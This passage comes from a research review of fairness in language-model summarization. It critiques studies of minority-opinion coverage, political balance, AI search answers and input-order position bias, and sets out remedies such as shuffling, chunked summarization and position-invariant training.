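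The workers' ratings agreed more with Equal Coverage for 17 summaries and with proportional representation for 8. Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but the sample is small. If each summary were equally likely to favor either measure, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Li and colleagues also compared Coverage Parity with second-order fairness, a score from Zhang and colleagues that measures how evenly the shortfalls are spread across groups. Coverage Parity matched the workers' view of which sentiment was overrepresented in 95 percent of 5,000 resampled groups, and second-order fairness did in 5 percent. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because resampling the same ratings doesn't add new evidence.

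The instructions are a more serious problem, because they told the workers what to count as fair. Workers had to list the different positive and negative opinions, with the help of a list from GPT-3.5, work out what percentage of each kind the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the two percentages were about equal. This rule counts an opinion once no matter how many reviewers hold it, so it already rejects proportional representation. The study therefore tests how well each measure matches a definition that Li and colleagues chose, and doesn't show which definition people would choose for themselves.

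That definition also differs from Equal Coverage. In the first version of the consultation example, the 4-1-0 summary includes all four of the supporters' points and the only point about cost. Under the workers' rule, these two groups have equal coverage, at 100 percent each, and the summary is unfair only to the hazard group. Under Equal Coverage, the supporters score 0.8 and the cost group scores 0.2.

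Even with such detailed instructions, the workers agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on Randolph's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi later asked people to choose the fairer of two summaries of Amazon reviews for *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), and agreement was 0.40. A measure can't match everyone's judgment of fairness if people disagree this much about summaries of eight short reviews.

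## Do summaries underrepresent minority opinions?

In the largest study of this question, summaries by 18 language models reflected minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was mostly small. It is hard to interpret, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support would produce a similar gap.

### The DeliberationBank study

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset of 3,000 written opinions on ten public issues. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States for each question. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

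Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six for each one. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on representativeness (how far it reflected their own perspective), informativeness, neutrality, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

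Having people rate every summary against hundreds of opinions is too slow and expensive, so the team trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict their ratings. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each quality. A one-point difference on the five-point rating scale corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in the model's score.

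The researchers trained DeliberationJudge on 80 percent of the human judgments and tested it on the rest. Its scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. This comparison favours DeliberationJudge because the other judges were given no human ratings. GPT-5 reached 0.37 on representativeness when its prompt included five rated examples, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

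DeliberationJudge also did much worse on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, where its scores correlated with people's ratings at between 0.05 and 0.23. The tests of minority opinions used only the original ten questions, on which it performs best. Even on those, its score for any one opinion is unreliable, so only averages over many opinions are informative.

### Two definitions of a minority

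The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Only those who answered "yes", rather than "no" or "I'm not sure", counted as the minority.

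The second definition relies on how unusual an opinion is. Software represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, so that similar responses lie close together. It then sorts the responses into groups, by stance for two-sided questions and by topic for open-ended ones, and calculates a score within each group:

Local outlier factor = average density around the response's nearest neighbours ÷ density around the response

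A response surrounded by similar ones scores about 1. A response whose 20 nearest neighbours are in areas twice as dense as its own scores 2. The researchers counted the highest-scoring tenth of each group as the minority. Since the tariff responses were already sorted by stance, this method picks out people on any side who give unusual reasons, rather than people on the less popular side.

DeliberationJudge then scored how well each model's summary represented each opinion. The gap is the average score for everyone else minus the average for the minority.

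| Minority | Question | Gap in score | Gap in rating points (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say their view differs from most people's | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Say their view differs from most people's | AI | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Statistical outliers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Statistical outliers | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Statistical outliers | All ten | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Randomly chosen people, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

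For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 on the average of all four qualities (0.622 for GPT-5 mini and 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B). The gaps in human ratings could be larger than those in the table, because a judge that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to give scores close to the average.

Few respondents met both definitions. One who claimed a minority view was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others also said. One of the outliers used AI to help ferment kombucha but did not claim to hold a minority view. The overlap is about what chance would produce, although the researchers call it strikingly low. Their figures imply that roughly 110 of the 1,000 tariff respondents said they held a minority view and 108 were outliers. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people, and these shared about 18. Whether people hold an unusual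 opinion therefore seems to have little to do with whether they think it is unusual.

### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison with randomly chosen people rules out small group size as the explanation for the lower scores. The gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 in all 18 models, so it isn't specific to one model.

The researchers take this consistency as evidence that the bias is universal. The consistency could also come from the judge, DeliberationJudge, which scored every summary. The 18 models ranged from GPT-5 to one with 0.6 billion parameters, so one might expect them to differ more in how they treat rare opinions.

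The judge was trained on ratings from people who had not written any of the summarized opinions. If one of them held a rare view, the source may not have contained it, so even a perfect summary would have left it out and received a low rating. The judge could therefore have learned to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Testing on the random groups can't reveal this problem, because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions. A better test would add an outlier's opinion to a summary and check whether the judge's score for that opinion rises as much as it would for an ordinary one.

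This explanation works less well for people who said they held a minority view, because few of their opinions were outliers. However, these people often expressed uncertainty, and the judge may also give hesitant opinions low scores. The researchers instead suggest that the summarizers leave out such opinions because they are less clear or confident.

Even with a perfect judge, a proportional summary could produce a gap in ratings. In the previous section's council example, the people who objected to the cost got 20 percent of the 4-1-0 summary, more than their 15 percent share of the responses. They would still probably rate it lower than the supporters would, because most of it would reflect the supporters' views. To show that a minority received less than its share, the researchers would have to measure how much of each summary was about the minority's views.

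Some of the missing opinions may also have been reasonable to leave out. The prompt was a request for "an overall summary of the comments", not for rare views, and few readers would expect a summary of 1,000 opinions to mention kombucha. The study therefore gives good reason to expect lower representativeness scores for minority opinions, but it doesn't establish that the summaries contained omission errors or broke a rule of proportional fairness.

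### Sorting public comments into themes

In a public consultation, a minority view can also disappear before anyone writes a summary, when officials or software sort the comments into themes. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four averaged 93 to 96 percent accuracy in identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But GPT-5.4 produced 237 themes on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 232, compared with 162 for Llama 3.3 70B and 137 for Mistral Medium.

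A model with fewer themes may have merged a rare argument into a common one, or it may have used fewer labels for the same arguments. The study did not test what a summary based on these themes would omit, but it shows that a check of support and opposition can miss large differences in how models organize the arguments.

### Who gets more space in reviews, tweets and news

Li and colleagues used their Coverage Parity measure to compare 13 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. Because each group was in the majority equally often, the results mainly reflect which kinds of content the summaries favored. The table shows which groups the models over- and underrepresented most, with the number of models in brackets.

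| Material | Most overrepresented | Most underrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative (13) | Positive (11), neutral (2) |
| Tweets, by political leaning | Left (13) | Centre (13) |
| News, by political leaning | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (13) |
| Tweets, by stance on a topic | Supporting (13) | Opposing (13) |
| News, by stance on a topic | Opposing (13) | Supporting (13) |

The models favoured left-leaning tweets but mostly favoured right-leaning news, so a fixed political preference can't explain both results. The agreement between models is impressive, but one entailment model measured coverage for all of them, so any error it makes on one group's texts would affect every result.

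Most of these imbalances were also small. On Amazon reviews, Coverage Parity was between 0.008 and 0.022, where 0 is perfectly even. The most unbalanced set of extracts that Li and colleagues could assemble scored 0.141. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.008 and also favoured negative reviews, so some of the imbalance may come from the reviews themselves.

Li and colleagues also separated the mostly negative sets of reviews from the mostly positive ones to see how summaries cover outnumbered groups. The figures below show how far the summaries' coverage of each group was above or below the average for all reviews in a set.

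| Model | Positive reviews, when most are negative | Negative reviews, when most are positive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.067 | +0.019 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.034 | −0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.077 | −0.011 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.047 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.076 | −0.005 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.065 | −0.029 |

The outnumbered group usually had below-average coverage, as it would in a proportional summary. But for five of the six models, being outnumbered reduced coverage more for positive reviewers than for negative ones. Group size alone doesn't explain that difference. The models may treat complaints as more informative than praise, which would make a lone critic more likely to appear in the summary than a lone positive reviewer.

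### Are larger models fairer?

Li and colleagues combined each model's results on the five collections into an overall score. A model would score 0 if it were the fairest of the 13 on every collection and 1 if it were the least fair on every one. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested in each family.

| Smaller and larger model | Equal Coverage (single summaries) | Coverage Parity (whole collections) |
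|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0.446, 0.444 | 0.598, 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B, 70B | 0.712, 0.520 | 0.634, 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 0.304, 0.341 | 0.442, 0.436 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.773, 0.356 | 0.574, 0.494 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27B | 0.212, 0.182 | 0.635, 0.517 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 0.709, 0.251 | 0.531, 0.313 |

The larger model was clearly fairer on both measures in four of the six families. GPT-4 was about as fair as GPT-3.5 on single summaries and slightly less fair across whole collections, while the larger Llama 3.1 model was slightly less fair than the smaller one on single summaries. Li and colleagues name Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model. It had the best average across the two measures, though it came first on neither.

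These scores exaggerate small differences because they show only where each model falls between the best and worst of the 13. On the political tweets, for example, the original Equal Coverage scores all lay between 0.043 and 0.048.

As discussed in the first section, Huang and colleagues often found that medium-sized models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B, summarized political news more fairly than the largest ones. Huang and colleagues tested newer models and used different measures from the other study, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But neither study supports assuming that the largest model will be the fairest.

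### Political leaning in news summaries

Huang and colleagues collected 742 articles about 181 events for their dataset, FairNews. In one test, they gave 13 models equal numbers of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, then used a classifier to estimate the political leaning of the summaries. If the summaries reflected the three groups equally, each group's share would be about 33 percent.

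The centre's share was only 4 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The right's share ranged from 38 percent for Gemma 3 1B to 66 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, with a left-wing share of 54 percent for the 1.5B version, but the 72B version had 27 percent left-wing content and 51 percent right-wing.

The centre's low share may come partly from the classifier. Huang and colleagues labelled articles by publisher and summaries by wording. An article in a centrist outlet can contain many sentences that a classifier would label left or right, for instance because they report what politicians said. If the classifier rarely labels anything centrist, the centre's share will be low even in a balanced summary. Running the classifier on the source articles would give a better baseline than 33 percent.

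Li and colleagues' results add to this doubt. They measured how well the summary covered each article, without classifying the summary's politics, and found that the left was the most underrepresented group in news for all 13 models. Three of the models overrepresented the centre. The two studies used different articles and models, so both results could be right, but it is not yet well established that summaries underrepresent the centre.

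### AI search answers

A search engine that writes an answer from several web pages can also use some of them much more than others. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including Google's AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with web search. They adapted Li and colleagues' coverage measures to measure how much each answer used the pages it cited, and applied them to 1,100 answers from each of these two systems. The table shows, in percentage points, how far coverage of some kinds of page was above or below the average for the pages cited in the same answer.

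| Cited pages | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Social media and forums | Not reported | −22.1 |

The effect of length is largely an artefact of the scoring method. The software split each page into chunks of about 100 words, compared every chunk with each statement in the answer, and kept the highest score, so longer pages had more chances to match. If each chunk had an independent 10 percent chance of matching a statement by accident, a page with ten chunks would have a 65 percent chance of at least one match.

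Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested this on part of their data by averaging the chunks' scores instead. The shortfall for short pages fell from 21.7 points to 1.1 for Google and disappeared for GPT-4o-mini. But averaging has the opposite fault: it can score a long page too low when the page contains one highly relevant passage and many irrelevant ones. The effect of length therefore remains uncertain.

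The results for forums and negative pages are more relevant to minority opinions, because many people publish their views on forums. These results suggest that Google can cite a Reddit discussion but use little of it. But if forum posts and negative pages tend to be short, the same artefact may explain part of these gaps. A search answer also need not use every source equally, since some pages are less useful for the question.

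Negative pages fared worse in Google's answers, while negative reviews fared better in the summaries that Li and colleagues studied. The systems and texts were very different, so these results don't conflict, but they make it hard to claim that language models generally favour or suppress criticism.

### Comparison with human summaries

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on reviews, tweets and debates, and found that many summaries failed their fairness test. About three quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews underrepresented at least one group. Unequal representation is a stronger reason to prefer a human summarizer if people represent groups more equally than models do.

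That figure partly reflects a demanding test. The groups were the five possible star ratings, and each source contained eight reviews. If only one reviewer gave three stars and all the reviews were equally long, the summary would pass only if at least 10 percent of it reflected that review. A short summary could easily fail without favouring praise or criticism overall.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the test to 100 human-written reference summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews. The table shows the percentage that failed under three methods of matching a summary to the reviews.

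| Matching method | Amazon, human | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Yelp, human | Yelp, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95.0 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 21.0 |
| BERTScore | 95.0 | 76.7 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| BARTScore | 91.7 | 93.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the human summaries were even less fair than GPT-3.5's. This holds for the first two methods, but under BARTScore slightly fewer human summaries failed than GPT-3.5 summaries. BARTScore estimates how probable the summary is given each group's reviews, and Li and colleagues chose it for their comparison because it agreed best with human judgments. Under BARTScore, the average shortfall was almost the same for human and GPT-3.5 summaries on Amazon but larger for human summaries on Yelp.

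Summary length may also have affected the comparison. In a separate test on tweets, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's one-sentence summaries were less fair than its three-sentence ones, so human summaries could have failed more often simply because they were shorter.

The comparison still shows that human summaries need to be checked for fairness before they can serve as a standard. It is weaker evidence about public consultations, where trained facilitators have more time and usually know that they are supposed to represent everyone. To compare facilitators with current models fairly, researchers would need to give both the same responses and word limit, then ask the respondents how well each summary represented them.

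## When input order decides whose view is kept

Position bias becomes a bias against people when their comments are grouped together in one part of the input. Ordinary filing can cause this without anyone trying to favour one group. A consultation website may export responses by date, regional offices may each send a batch, or an official may separate supporters from opponents before pasting the text into a prompt.

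### The same comments in two orders

Suppose a council receives 90 comments on a plan to merge its libraries, 30 from each of three districts. Half the commenters in each district support the plan. Supporters organized early, so they wrote 24 of the first 30 comments, 15 of the next 30 and 6 of the last 30. The three districts sent comments at the same rate.

The summarizer has a lead bias. It takes half of the summary from the first third of the input and a quarter from each of the other thirds, with no preference within a third. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are a group's proportions of the comments in each third, then:

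Group's share of the summary = 0.5 × g₁ + 0.25 × g₂ + 0.25 × g₃

| Group | Share of the comments | Share of the summary, input sorted by district | Share of the summary, input sorted by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Centre | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| South | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Supporters | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Opponents | 50% | 50% | 42.5% |

Sorting by district gives North twice as much space as either of the other districts, while sorting by date favours the supporters. An official who checked only the balance between districts would see nothing wrong with the summary of the date-sorted input.

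A different position bias would underrepresent different people. If the model took 40 percent from the first third, 20 percent from the middle third and 40 percent from the last, sorting by district would reduce Centre to 20 percent. Sorting by date would leave supporters and opponents level, because the extra supporters at the beginning would balance the extra opponents at the end.

By the same formula, order is harmless when a group makes up the same proportion of each third of the input. The group's share of the summary then equals its share of the comments, however strongly the model favours one position.

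### Tweets grouped by dialect

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of input order using tweets on 25 topics. Each topic had 90 tweets, 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. These labels come from location and census data, so they don't establish any author's race. Seven abstractive models wrote five-sentence summaries from four versions of each input. Three versions grouped the tweets by dialect, with a different group first each time, and the fourth mixed them.

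When the tweets were grouped, the summaries by three older models, BART, LED and PRIMERA, shared up to three times as many words with the beginning of the input as with later parts. T5, PEGASUS and GPT-3.5 showed only a weak bias. When the tweets were mixed, no model showed a noticeable preference for any position.

To measure fairness, Olabisi and Agrawal calculated how similar each summary was to each group's tweets and subtracted the lowest similarity from the highest. Averaged over the seven models, this gap was 0.14 with White-aligned tweets first, 0.11 with Hispanic-aligned tweets first and 0.09 with African-American English tweets first, compared with 0.04 when the groups' tweets were mixed.

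Across the three grouped versions, each dialect came first, second and third once. Averaging the published similarity scores by position therefore separates the effect of order from that of dialect:

| Model | Similarity to the first group | Second group | Third group | Fairness gap, mixed tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
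| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

For six of the models, the first group gained and the other two did about equally well, which suggests lead bias rather than middle neglect. Claude 3 Opus's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from those in African-American English in all four versions, so Olabisi and Agrawal's figures don't support their claim that all the abstractive models favoured the first group. Some of that difference may come from the measure, since a summary in standard English may resemble White-aligned tweets in wording even if it draws equally on all three groups' tweets.

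GPT-3.5 had a similar leaning when the tweets were mixed. Putting the African-American English tweets first offset that leaning and reduced the gap from 0.05 to 0.02. A good fairness score can therefore come from two biases that happen to cancel each other out.

Text quality hardly changed with the order. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.14 or 0.15 in every version, and the average BERTScore was between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who checked only these scores would not have noticed that the summaries favoured different groups. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) shuffled documents or sorted them by similarity to the reference summary, and found no significant change in quality scores on any collection except WCEP-10. It described summarizers as insensitive to document order, but quality scores alone can't establish that.

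Olabisi and Agrawal suggest that models favour early text only when similar texts are grouped together, but they don't show why grouping would have this effect. A simpler possible explanation for the even scores on mixed tweets is that any stretch of a well-mixed input contains all three groups, so a model could favour the beginning without favouring a group. In their example summary of mixed tweets, BART's first two sentences copy the fourth of the 90 tweets almost exactly. That is only one example, and the overall word-overlap results suggest that models don't favour early text when tweets are mixed.

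The human-written summaries showed no position bias either, but their writers saw only the mixed tweets. They might also have favoured the first group if the tweets had been sorted by group.

### News articles with opposing stances

In a December 2025 experiment, Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash supportive, neutral and opposed articles about abortion and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that "fairly represents all sides". The first article still had the BERTScore advantage described earlier, and its lead over second place was largest for articles that supported abortion rights. As with the tweets, scores for second and third place did not differ significantly.

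These effects are modest, with position accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and about 4 percent for opposed ones. Ma attributes them to the model adopting the vocabulary and argumentative structure of the first article. If so, the first article may shape how the overview presents the debate without displacing the other articles' arguments. A researcher could test this by listing each article's main arguments and counting how many appear in the overview for each input order.

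The experiment covered one model, one topic and articles of up to about 1,600 words from six large US outlets. Ma proposes testing other model families and other issues, such as gun control and immigration.

Ma also warns that Google's AI Overviews may give too much weight to pages that rank highly in search results. The experiment didn't test that product. A high rank is partly a judgment of relevance, so relying more on the top page isn't necessarily unfair. It would be a problem if a small difference in rank between two equally relevant pages decided whose account framed the answer.

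Huang and colleagues found no comparable effect in political news. They tested a random order and the three orders described earlier, each of which put a chosen political side first. Order had no statistically significant effect on summary quality or on any of the five fairness measures, so their other results are averages over the four orders.

However, their equality gap doesn't record which side is ahead. Suppose a summary is 50 percent left, 30 percent centre and 20 percent right when a left-wing article comes first, and the reverse when a right-wing article comes first. The gap is 30 points in both cases, so a test of the gap would find no effect, even though the order decided which side got the most space. Their measure of ratio fairness has the same weakness when the source contains equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles.

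A large effect would probably still have shown up. If a model already leans to the right, putting a right-wing article first should widen the gap and putting a left-wing one first should narrow it, as happened when order changed the gap for GPT-3.5 with the tweets. The result is reasonable evidence against a large effect in these models, but it doesn't rule out one as small as Ma's.

### A thousand opinions in one list

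The DeliberationBank study, discussed in the previous section, also tested the effect of input order and found no consistent pattern. Its abstract nevertheless lists order bias among the risks of using language models to summarize public deliberation.

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarized opinions on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, first with 500 opinions as input and then with 1,000. DeliberationJudge, the small model trained to predict people's ratings, scored how well the summaries represented each opinion. The researchers averaged the scores for each group of 20 consecutive positions in the list. These averages fluctuated but didn't rise or fall steadily from the start of the list to the end.

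This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a representativeness score depends on whether the summary contains a person's view, not on where in the input that view appeared. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people support a policy, their comments are spread evenly through the list, and the model uses only the first 100 comments. The summary will still report the support, so supporters near the end of the list will score as high as those near the beginning. Average scores could therefore be flat across the list even though the model didn't use nine tenths of it.

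The researchers' result suggests that a person's place in the original list made little difference to how well the summary represented them. But the researchers did not compare this list with one sorted by stance, so the result doesn't show that the same models would treat opponents of the tariffs equally if all their comments came last.

### Is shuffling enough?

Shuffling the comments before summarizing them works well for large groups. In the library example, it gives each district 33 percent of the summary on average, and in about three quarters of shuffles, a given district's share would be within 2 percentage points of that. When the comments were sorted by district, North received 50 percent. Olabisi and Agrawal recommend shuffling for this reason, at least when the texts come from different social groups.

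Their figure of 0.04 for mixed tweets doesn't show how balanced each summary was. They used one fixed mixed order for each topic and averaged the similarities over all 25 topics before comparing the groups. A summary that leaned towards one dialect could therefore cancel out a summary of another topic that leaned away from it, as can happen in Coverage Parity.

People affected by a consultation usually get one summary, made from the responses in one order. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) found that the sentiment of summaries varied considerably when the same film reviews were randomly reordered. GPT-4's summaries varied less than those of most other systems, so stronger models may reduce the problem.

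A single shuffle is riskiest for small groups. In the earlier consultation with 100 responses, 15 people objected to the cost and 5 reported a safety hazard. Suppose a model uses only the first 20 and last 20 responses. If the council sorts the responses by topic and the hazard reports end up in the middle, the summary will leave them out every time. After a random shuffle, the chance that all of a group's responses fall in the unused middle depends on its size:

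| People who raise the point | Chance that the model uses none of their responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | About 7% |
| 15 | Less than 0.05% |

Real models rarely ignore part of the input so completely, but partial neglect would still put small groups at greater risk of omission than large ones. The summary may also leave out responses from the favoured part of the input, so the true chance of omission is higher.

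Shuffling the inputs would prevent position bias from consistently working against the same group across many consultations, but individual summaries could still leave things out. If an unlucky shuffle causes a summary to omit a real hazard, the council may not learn of it, even if the procedure was fair to everyone in advance.

Shuffling also does not change which content a model prefers. Claude 3 Opus had about the same fairness gap whether the tweets were grouped or mixed, so changing the order did not help the group with the lowest similarity.

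The original order can also carry information. If a council revises its plan halfway through a consultation, early and late comments are about different proposals. A reply may make no sense without the comment it answers. Shuffling the comments without keeping their dates and reply links could leave the model unable to tell which proposal a person opposed.

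## What reduces uneven omission

Shuffling stops position bias from always working against the same people, but the model still uses some parts of its input less than others. Other methods change how the model receives the source, what the prompt asks for or how the model is trained. Each test below measured either position bias or the representation of groups, but not both, so a method that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

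### Summarizing the source in parts

One remedy for a model that neglects the middle of long inputs is to give it shorter ones. Ravaut and colleagues tested two ways to do this, both of which divide the source into blocks of about 1,500 words without splitting sentences.

To merge summaries of the parts:

1. The model summarizes each block separately.
2. It reads all the block summaries in order and writes one summary of them.

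To update a running summary:

1. The model summarizes the first block.
2. It reads that summary together with the next block and writes a new version.
3. It repeats this until the last block, and the last version is the final summary.

Summarizing a source of six blocks takes seven model calls by merging or six by updating, but less computation overall than processing the whole source in one call. For a source of n words split into blocks of m words, computation grows with n × m instead of n², so six blocks need about a sixth as much.

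The test used MiddleSum, the collection whose reference summaries take nothing from the openings of the sources. The scores measure how many facts a summary shares with the reference. The table averages the published scores of four open models (two sizes of Llama 2, Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B). In the second column, the prompt also asked the model to pay attention to the middle of the source.

| Sources | One pass | One pass, prompt about the middle | Merging | Running update |
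|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 13.3 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| PubMed papers | 12.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| Government reports | 10.6 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Screenplays | 8.2 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| News (Multi-News) | 14.2 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 10.2 |

Both methods helped with scientific papers and hurt with news. Ravaut and colleagues suspect that the methods suit papers because papers are already divided into sections. Even on papers, not every model gained, and Xgen-7B did worse on arXiv with both methods. GPT-3.5 did not benefit overall. Its score for word pairs shared with the reference summary fell from 12.3 to 8.6 with merging and to 12.0 with updating.

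Some of the gains may come from fitting the whole source into the context window rather than from reducing position bias. The sources averaged about 11,000 tokens, but Llama 2's context window holds 4,000 and those of Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B hold 8,000. In a single pass, these models never received the end of a typical source, but they could process all of it when it was split. GPT-3.5 could fit most of the sources into its window of 16,000 tokens, which may be why it gained nothing.

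### Why a second test found harm

Wan and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-4o, treating each document or section as a block. For merging, they combined the summaries either two at a time or all at once. On every collection, the results were less faithful than a summary written in one pass with a plain prompt.

Updating also created a new position bias. On three collections, the plots of faithfulness by position had gaps. The scoring credits each summary sentence to one document, so a gap seems to mean that no sentence drew on the documents in that position. This result measures omission, unlike most of Wan and colleagues' scores.

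A simple calculation shows how updating can favour the end. Suppose each new version gives half its space to the newest block and half to the previous summary. After six blocks, the final summary is divided like this:

| Block | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary | 3% | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |

To represent every block equally, the model would have to give the second block half of the updated summary, the third block a third and the sixth block a sixth. Wan and colleagues also saw the opposite failure, in which the model kept its existing summary and the first document dominated.

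The two studies used different measures, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ravaut and colleagues' score rises when a summary contains more of the reference's facts, even if it also contains errors, while Wan and colleagues' score measures only how accurate the summary's sentences are. Merging could plausibly keep more facts and also add errors, because the model writes the final summary from the block summaries and can't check them against the source.

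The models differed too. GPT-4o could read its inputs in one pass, so it had less to gain from splitting. GPT-3.5 gained little from splitting in the other study. Wan and colleagues also say they did not tune their prompts rigorously. Together, the results support splitting a paper too long for the model's context window, but give little reason to split a source that a strong model can read whole.

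Neither study tested collections of opinions, where merging could harm small groups. Suppose the five reports of a safety hazard in the earlier consultation are spread over five blocks of 20 responses, one in each. Each block summary could reasonably leave out its single report, and the model that merges the summaries would then receive no mention of the hazard. If all five reports were in the same block, they would make up a quarter of it, and its summary would be much less likely to omit them.

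### Prompts about position and summaries from several orders

Asking the model to focus on the middle is easy, but the table above shows no consistent gain from it. When Wan and colleagues added an instruction to focus on the middle documents, GPT-4o became more faithful to them on arXiv and DiverseSumm. However, the instruction that worked best for the middle documents was to focus on the top ones on PubMed and the bottom ones on DiverseSumm, so the model was evidently not following the instructions very closely.

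Another method, which takes more computation, has the model summarize the same documents in every possible order and then combine the summaries. A document in the middle of one input comes first in another, so no document is always in a bad position. Five documents already have 120 possible orders, so the full procedure is impractical for a large collection. In Wan and colleagues' test, the combined summaries were less faithful than a single summary on every collection, but the scores don't show whether the combined summaries covered the documents more evenly.

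For public comments, summarizing the responses in a few random orders might be enough. In the earlier example, where the model used only the first 20 and last 20 of 100 responses, a single shuffle had about a 7 percent chance of leaving all five hazard reports unused. With three independent shuffles, the chance that all three summaries miss them because of their position is about 0.04 percent. For a point that only one person raised, that chance is still 22 percent. The model would also have to keep the point when it combined the summaries.

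### Training a model to ignore position

*Make Position Uninformative* tries to remove position bias by changing the order of documents in training examples. Search software usually lists the closest matches first, so the wrong documents near the top look most like the right one. Suppose the right document looks convincing 80 percent of the time, while a wrong one looks convincing 40 percent of the time in first place but only 10 percent in last place. The right document is then twice as likely as a wrong one to look convincing in first place, and eight times as likely in last place. A model trained on such examples learns to give more weight to documents near the end.

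The paper expresses this as a formula for the weight r that an ideal reader would give to the document in position j:

log r(j) = log π(j) + log [F₁(x) ÷ F₀ⱼ(x)] + c

Here π(j) is how often the right document is in position j. F₁(x) is how likely the text x is for a right document, F₀ⱼ(x) is how likely x is for a wrong document in position j, and c is the same for every position. If the right document is equally likely to be in any position and the wrong ones are shuffled, position no longer affects the weight.

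The training method has three steps:

1. Put the document with the answer in a random position among 20 and shuffle the others.
2. Give the model only that document and record its answer.
3. Train a small set of added parameters so that the model gives the same answer when it reads all 20.

On 735 held-out questions, Vicuna-7B's average accuracy rose from 52.0 to 60.7 percent, and its accuracy at the worst position rose from 46.7 to 55.1 percent. Both figures also rose in all 12 comparisons across six open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with average gains of 4.5 to 11.4 points. Training Vicuna-7B took 51 minutes on one graphics processor.

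All the tests of position used question answering or retrieval. Summarization appeared only in a check for side effects, where the scores of Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks changed by at most 1.4 points. Those scores don't measure which parts of the source the summaries used, so it isn't known whether the training makes omission more even.

This training may suit summarization poorly because it teaches a model to answer as if the other 19 documents were absent, while a summary of 20 documents should usually draw on many of them. It also shortened Qwen2.5-7B's meeting summaries from an average of 71 words to 54, and a shorter summary has to leave more out. Training on the dataset's own short answers shortened the summaries even more, to 15 words.

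### Training a model to prefer fairer summaries

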